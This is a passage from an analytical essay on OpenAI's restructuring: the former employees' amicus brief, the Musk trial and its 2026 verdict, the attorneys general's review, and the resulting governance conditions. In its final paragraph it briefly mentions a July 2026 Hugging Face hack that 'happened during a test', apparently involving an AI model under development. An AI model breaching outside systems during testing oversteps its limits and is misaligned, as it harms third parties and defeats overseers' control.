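Markov's view is also hard to reconcile with the argument he shared with the other eleven. He thought the Charter had provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. If so, OpenAI would lose less by ending nonprofit control than the brief suggests. One can hold both views by thinking a weak check is worth keeping in case a later board uses it, but the brief's argument depends on the check having some value.

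Markov had financial interests on both sides. He worked for a competitor, but told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

### OpenAI's reply and the objection about Musk

OpenAI did not directly address what Markov had written about Altman. A spokesperson said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and that OpenAI was adopting the same structure as xAI and as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked.

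The first part of this answer misses the objection, because the twelve had predicted that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI is fair as a point about whether public benefit corporations are respectable, but neither company had raised money and hired staff as a charity before changing its form. OpenAI's better argument was that it could not raise the money it needed while the nonprofit had control, and that the nonprofit would hold an increasingly valuable stake to fund its mission. Someone who thinks a charity can do more good with a great deal of money than with a veto over an AI company could reasonably prefer this. The twelve evidently thought control mattered more, because money does not let a charity stop an unsafe release.

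Another objection was that the brief helped a competitor. In February 2025, a group led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which rejected the bid. In the week the brief was filed, OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying "nonstop" to slow its business for his own benefit. Markov answered on X that the filing had nothing to do with Musk and "everything to do with the public interest". He was speaking for himself, but his post is consistent with the brief, whose argument rested on OpenAI's mission rather than on anything owed to Musk.

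Musk's motives matter to what would have followed if he had won, though not to whether the argument is sound. According to Ruwitch (2026), by the time of the trial he was asking for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, but he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit business dismantled. This would have helped xAI a good deal. The twelve former employees wanted a narrower result, but they could not choose the remedy in Musk's case. The open letter that Krueger and Lessig both signed less than two weeks after the brief avoided this problem by appealing to public officials.

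### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers turned down the brief on 1 May 2025, in three sentences of a footnote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" that she needed to resolve.

The reason is that she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would give him a legal claim. She was therefore already assuming that OpenAI's leaders had made the promises Musk alleged, so twelve people confirming that the leaders made promises added nothing. The employees' memories could also have done little to help her answer some of the questions she did have to decide.

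| Musk's claim | Question before the judge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Could a set of emails from 2015 to 2019 amount to a stated contract? | No, dismissed |
| Implied contract | Had he alleged conduct that could create a contract without one? | Yes, allowed |
| Fraud | Had he identified specific false promises made to obtain his money? | Yes, allowed |
| False advertising | Had he relied on OpenAI's public statements? | No, dismissed; he had helped to write them |
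| Racketeering | Had he described a pattern of racketeering in how the defendants ran OpenAI? | No, dismissed, with permission to try again |

She had already allowed another claim in March, for breach of charitable trust. It was the closest to the former employees' concerns because it alleged that OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose.

Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the brief was true when she refused it. She neither confirmed nor rejected its accounts of the 2020 meeting and of how OpenAI recruited people, and no lawyer had cross-examined the twelve former employees. In the same footnote she rejected documents that OpenAI had asked her to consider, also as unhelpful, so the footnote does not suggest that she favoured the company.

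The judge had been more receptive to outsiders a few months earlier. Encode, an advocacy group, had offered its views on the restructuring in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), and she accepted them. Encode addressed the injunction, where a judge has to weigh the public interest, and mostly argued about what the change would mean for society. The former employees wrote about meetings and promises, and filed after she had decided on the injunction. Both differences probably counted against them.

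The former employees' evidence would also have had limits at a trial. Musk's fraud claim depended on promises made to him by email between 2015 and early 2019, and a staff meeting in late 2020 came too late to have persuaded him to donate. The meeting could still have helped show how OpenAI's leaders understood the mission, which is relevant to a charitable trust. But the brief was mainly evidence of what OpenAI had told its employees, who were not suing.

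### The trial and its outcome

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's and Microsoft's last requests to avoid a trial and sent the charitable trust claim to a jury, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

At least one of the twelve seems to have later testified as a witness. On 7 May 2026 Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, according to Piedmont Exedra. She is apparently the Rosemary Campbell of the brief. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded her AGI readiness team. She told the jury that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products. As an example, she said Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks' *Former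 OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026)).

Kokotajlo had made a similar allegation in June 2024, and Microsoft had denied it. Campbell made hers under oath, where OpenAI's lawyers could question her, so it deserves more weight than an allegation in the press. Her testimony also somewhat supports the brief's worry about commercial pressure on safety. But what she described happened while the nonprofit was still in control, so it counts against the idea that nonprofit control was enough to prevent such lapses.

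OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. In 2025 OpenAI had argued that the time limit for the fraud claim began in 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss the claim on that ground because the email concerned a different entity from the charity at the centre of Musk's allegations.

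According to The Decoder (2026), Musk complained that the court had decided the case on timing and that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. That overstates the verdict, since the jury did not find that they had stolen anything. The verdict also did not settle OpenAI's arguments at trial that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

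Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His companies are suing OpenAI separately in Texas, alleging that it conspired with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That case, which does not concern the nonprofit, goes to a jury in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

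## The letter to the attorneys general of April 2025

On 17 April 2025, six days after Lessig filed the former employees' brief, a larger group made a related case in *Not for Private Gain*, a letter to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. Both officials could act without Musk's lawsuit. The group published the letter on 23 April. The signatories include "Gretchen Krueger, OpenAI 2019-2024".

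According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, the letter's main writers were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI; and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. More than 30 people signed it, many of them professors of law or economics. Three were Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Ten had worked at OpenAI, including Hedley, and five of those (Krueger, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Sastry) had also signed the brief. Hinton said he was glad of an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

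### Why two state officials had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. State law gives that job mainly to the attorney general. Delaware had a say because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had a say because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. OpenAI needed approval from both attorneys general, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025).

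The signatories pointed out that the restructuring would reduce this power. Attorneys general supervise charities but have no comparable authority over a public benefit corporation. If the nonprofit had given up control, they could still have checked how it spent its money, but not how OpenAI developed AGI.

### The case for keeping control

The argument starts from OpenAI's charitable purpose, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, but it can also conflict with it. The signatories quoted Brockman, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", and the Charter, under which OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. So a plan that helps OpenAI compete isn't necessarily good for the charity, and the charity's directors have to show that the plan serves its purpose.

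The signatories then cited a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*. The court held that people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that clearly threatens the purpose exceeds the charity's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. The signatories thought giving up control of OpenAI was such a threat.

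They also argued that no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over one of the world's leading AI companies, because money could not buy it the same influence elsewhere. They compared OpenAI's plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, which had petitioned Bonta on 9 April, had put more emphasis on whether OpenAI's nonprofit would get a fair price.

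Obsolete suggested a possible exception to the claim that no price could be enough. An independent charity with $150 billion could lobby for binding national and international safeguards, which might do more for humanity than controlling one AI company among several. This is a real problem for that claim, but less of one for the case against OpenAI's actual plan, since OpenAI had proposed to spend the money on health care, education and science. The signatories also noted that OpenAI had put no value on control, since the nonprofit would only exchange its existing financial interest for shares.

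Finally, they argued that neither the public nor its officials can hold the directors of a public benefit corporation to a duty to the public. Only shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance between profit and the mission, and shareholders mostly have reason to want more profit.

The letter includes a table of six safeguards that existed at the time:

1. Profit came second to the charitable purpose.
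2. OpenAI's leaders had a duty to that purpose which the attorneys general could enforce.
3. Investors' profits had a cap.
4. OpenAI had committed itself to a board with an independent majority.
5. AGI would belong to the nonprofit.
6. The stop-and-assist commitment applied.

The signatories were confident only that the restructuring would end the first two safeguards. Press reports suggested that the caps would go, and AGI would by default belong to the new corporation. OpenAI had not said what would happen to the last safeguard or to the independent majority, so the table partly reflects how little it had disclosed. The first two safeguards matter most, because a company with no enforceable duty to its mission can drop the others when they become expensive.

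### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wanted the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and to get answers to thirteen questions. The signatories asked what analyses the board had done, what alternatives it had considered, and why the safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. On conflicts of interest, they asked which directors were taking part in the decision, what each stood to gain, and whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring. They also asked who would have any recourse if the new corporation clearly harmed humanity.

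They also wanted a stronger board, with enough expertise to notice when the business departed from the mission and a majority of directors who had no personal interest in the business. They said the board needed its own staff and budget to oversee a company with thousands of employees and a valuation of $300 billion. They wanted management to give directors regular updates and prompt answers. They also wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision to leave the board.

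These requests are much more specific than those in Krueger's resignation thread, where she asked for accountability without saying to whom. Under the letter's proposals, OpenAI's managers would answer to an informed board, and the board would answer to two elected officials.

The requests also imply that the old structure had not worked well. The signatories listed lapses under nonprofit control, including rushed safety tests and the restrictive exit agreements. They anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that if OpenAI breaks an enforceable commitment, the answer is to enforce it. The reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on state officials' willingness to police an AI company's decisions.

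### OpenAI's change of plan and its defence

OpenAI's first response was much like its reply to the brief, and it again said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Goldman reported that, according to the group, no one who had signed the letter worked there.

On 5 May, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Altman told employees that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices, according to Fortune (2025). The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, without profit caps. The letter may have contributed to the decision, but how much is unclear. Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, and her department credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

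Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers made the company's case to Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were answering the California nonprofits' petition rather than the letter Krueger signed, and they defended the revised plan, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Still, the lawyers' three main points are relevant to both plans.

The first was capital. GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and the lawyers wrote that donations could never pay for growth on this scale. Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure.

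Investors wanted a simpler capital structure, and OpenAI had pointed to its unfamiliar profit caps, but the signatories had argued that this did not explain why nonprofit control had to end. The caps are separate from the question of who governs the company. One signatory, the economist Luigi Zingales, doubted that the caps were much of an obstacle, since they allowed investors a hundred times their money. OpenAI's change of plan seems to support the signatories, because it kept a form of nonprofit control without driving off the company's main new investor. SoftBank, which had recently put in $30 billion, said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". But Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, which reports the remark, suggests that the revised plan weakened nonprofit control while appearing to keep it.

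OpenAI's lawyers also argued that if OpenAI fell behind its competitors, a few companies with no charitable mission could end up controlling AGI. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. This is probably OpenAI's best argument, because a charity that controls an uncompetitive AI company can do little to influence AGI. The Charter also supports it, stating that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective.

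The signatories answered that this argument assumes humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its rivals. They thought OpenAI differed from those rivals mainly in its nonprofit's duty to the public, which the restructuring would remove. If the worry was China, they said, OpenAI could help another American developer instead. This is a good reply to someone who would give up that duty to win the race. It doesn't settle how far behind a charity should be willing to fall to keep the duty, and neither side estimated how much the old structure disadvantaged OpenAI.

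The lawyers' third point was that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history, with a large shareholding and access to OpenAI's technology. It could then spread AI's benefits through work in areas such as health and education. The signatories had already objected that the wealth would come from a financial interest the nonprofit already had, and that charity law ties its assets to a specific purpose. Spreading AI's benefits fits part of that purpose but does little to make AGI safe.

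OpenAI's defence is weakest on the directors' duties. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would control the new corporation "just as" it controlled the existing business. But the mission came first in the existing business, and the lawyers acknowledged that Delaware law would require the new corporation's directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people affected.

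Five people, not including Krueger, had raised this problem three days earlier in a follow-up letter under the name Not For Private Gain (2025). They explained that the nonprofit's power to fire directors would not solve it. If a director put profit first because the law required a balance, any replacement would have the same duty and might make the same choice. They added that nobody had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission in any reported Delaware case. They proposed writing the priority of the mission into the new corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding document.

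OpenAI's lawyers also quoted the brief that Krueger had signed. They used its description of nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard" to argue that the 2019 structure had protected the mission. They used the brief fairly, but their argument does little to support changing that structure.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Jennings hired independent lawyers and financial advisers to examine the deal, then issued a statement that she did not object. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that sets conditions for his consent. The table compares the outcome with the six safeguards.

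| Safeguard | Signatories' view of the first plan | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the purpose | No | Yes on safety and security; otherwise no |
| Enforceable duty to the purpose | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions themselves |
| Capped profits | Reportedly no | No; the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares and may receive more |
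| Independent majority on the board | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Kept as a principle, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

The attorneys general obtained a narrower version of the first safeguard than the follow-up letter had proposed. The certificate of incorporation requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. They may consider those interests on other matters, such as lobbying. The nonprofit also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's full powers are set out in a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when the deal was completed.

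The second safeguard survives in a more complicated form. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and the attorneys general can act if the nonprofit uses these powers against its mission. But shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. A bigger problem is that the two boards were almost identical. At first only Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board, and a second such director was due within a year. If the corporation's directors neglected the mission, it would mostly be up to them to remove themselves. The conditions require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties from the corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

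The attorneys general also gained some regular oversight. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the corporation's mission. This notice does not let an attorney general block the change, so one who objected would presumably have to go to court. The conditions also do not require OpenAI to publish answers to the signatories' thirteen questions, and the two offices saw documents that the public has not seen.

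It is harder to tell whether the public lost money when OpenAI removed the profit caps. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In 2023 it reportedly held about 2% of the business, plus the right to all profit above the caps. The new stake is probably better if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but the old arrangement could have been worth far more if OpenAI builds AGI and earns the enormous sums its leaders once predicted. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to calculate the difference. The warrant also rewards rapid growth, which gives the nonprofit a financial reason not to delay a release.

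OpenAI kept the independent majority, although the corporation's board decides for itself who counts as independent. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, except for its powers over safety and the choice of directors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

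The status of the stop-and-assist commitment depends on how one reads the conditions. According to Delaware's announcement, the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's memorandum requires the corporation only to publish the Charter, though it describes the Charter as the principles the corporation will use. Neither document makes clear what would trigger the commitment.

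Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which four people signed in November, calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Krueger did not sign it, so it is not evidence of her view of the deal. Other critics thought the deal was "full of holes", according to the headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

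### The conditions in 2026

The events of 2026 tested the new structure only indirectly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's safety tests, but this does not show that the nonprofit's committee used its power to halt a release. The outside assessors OpenAI named in November will report to that committee. This partly meets a recommendation made a year earlier in Not For Private Gain, which argued that part-time directors could not oversee OpenAI without full-time staff and outside experts.

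The hack of Hugging Face in July happened during a test, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and better oversight of that work might have prevented the hack. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter of 31 July, blamed the absence of meaningful federal oversight for leaving people in unnecessary danger. Its signatories evidently did not think that conditions agreed with two states were enough. The laws that fifteen attorneys general cited in their August letter to OpenAI would apply to any AI company, whether or not a charity controlled it.
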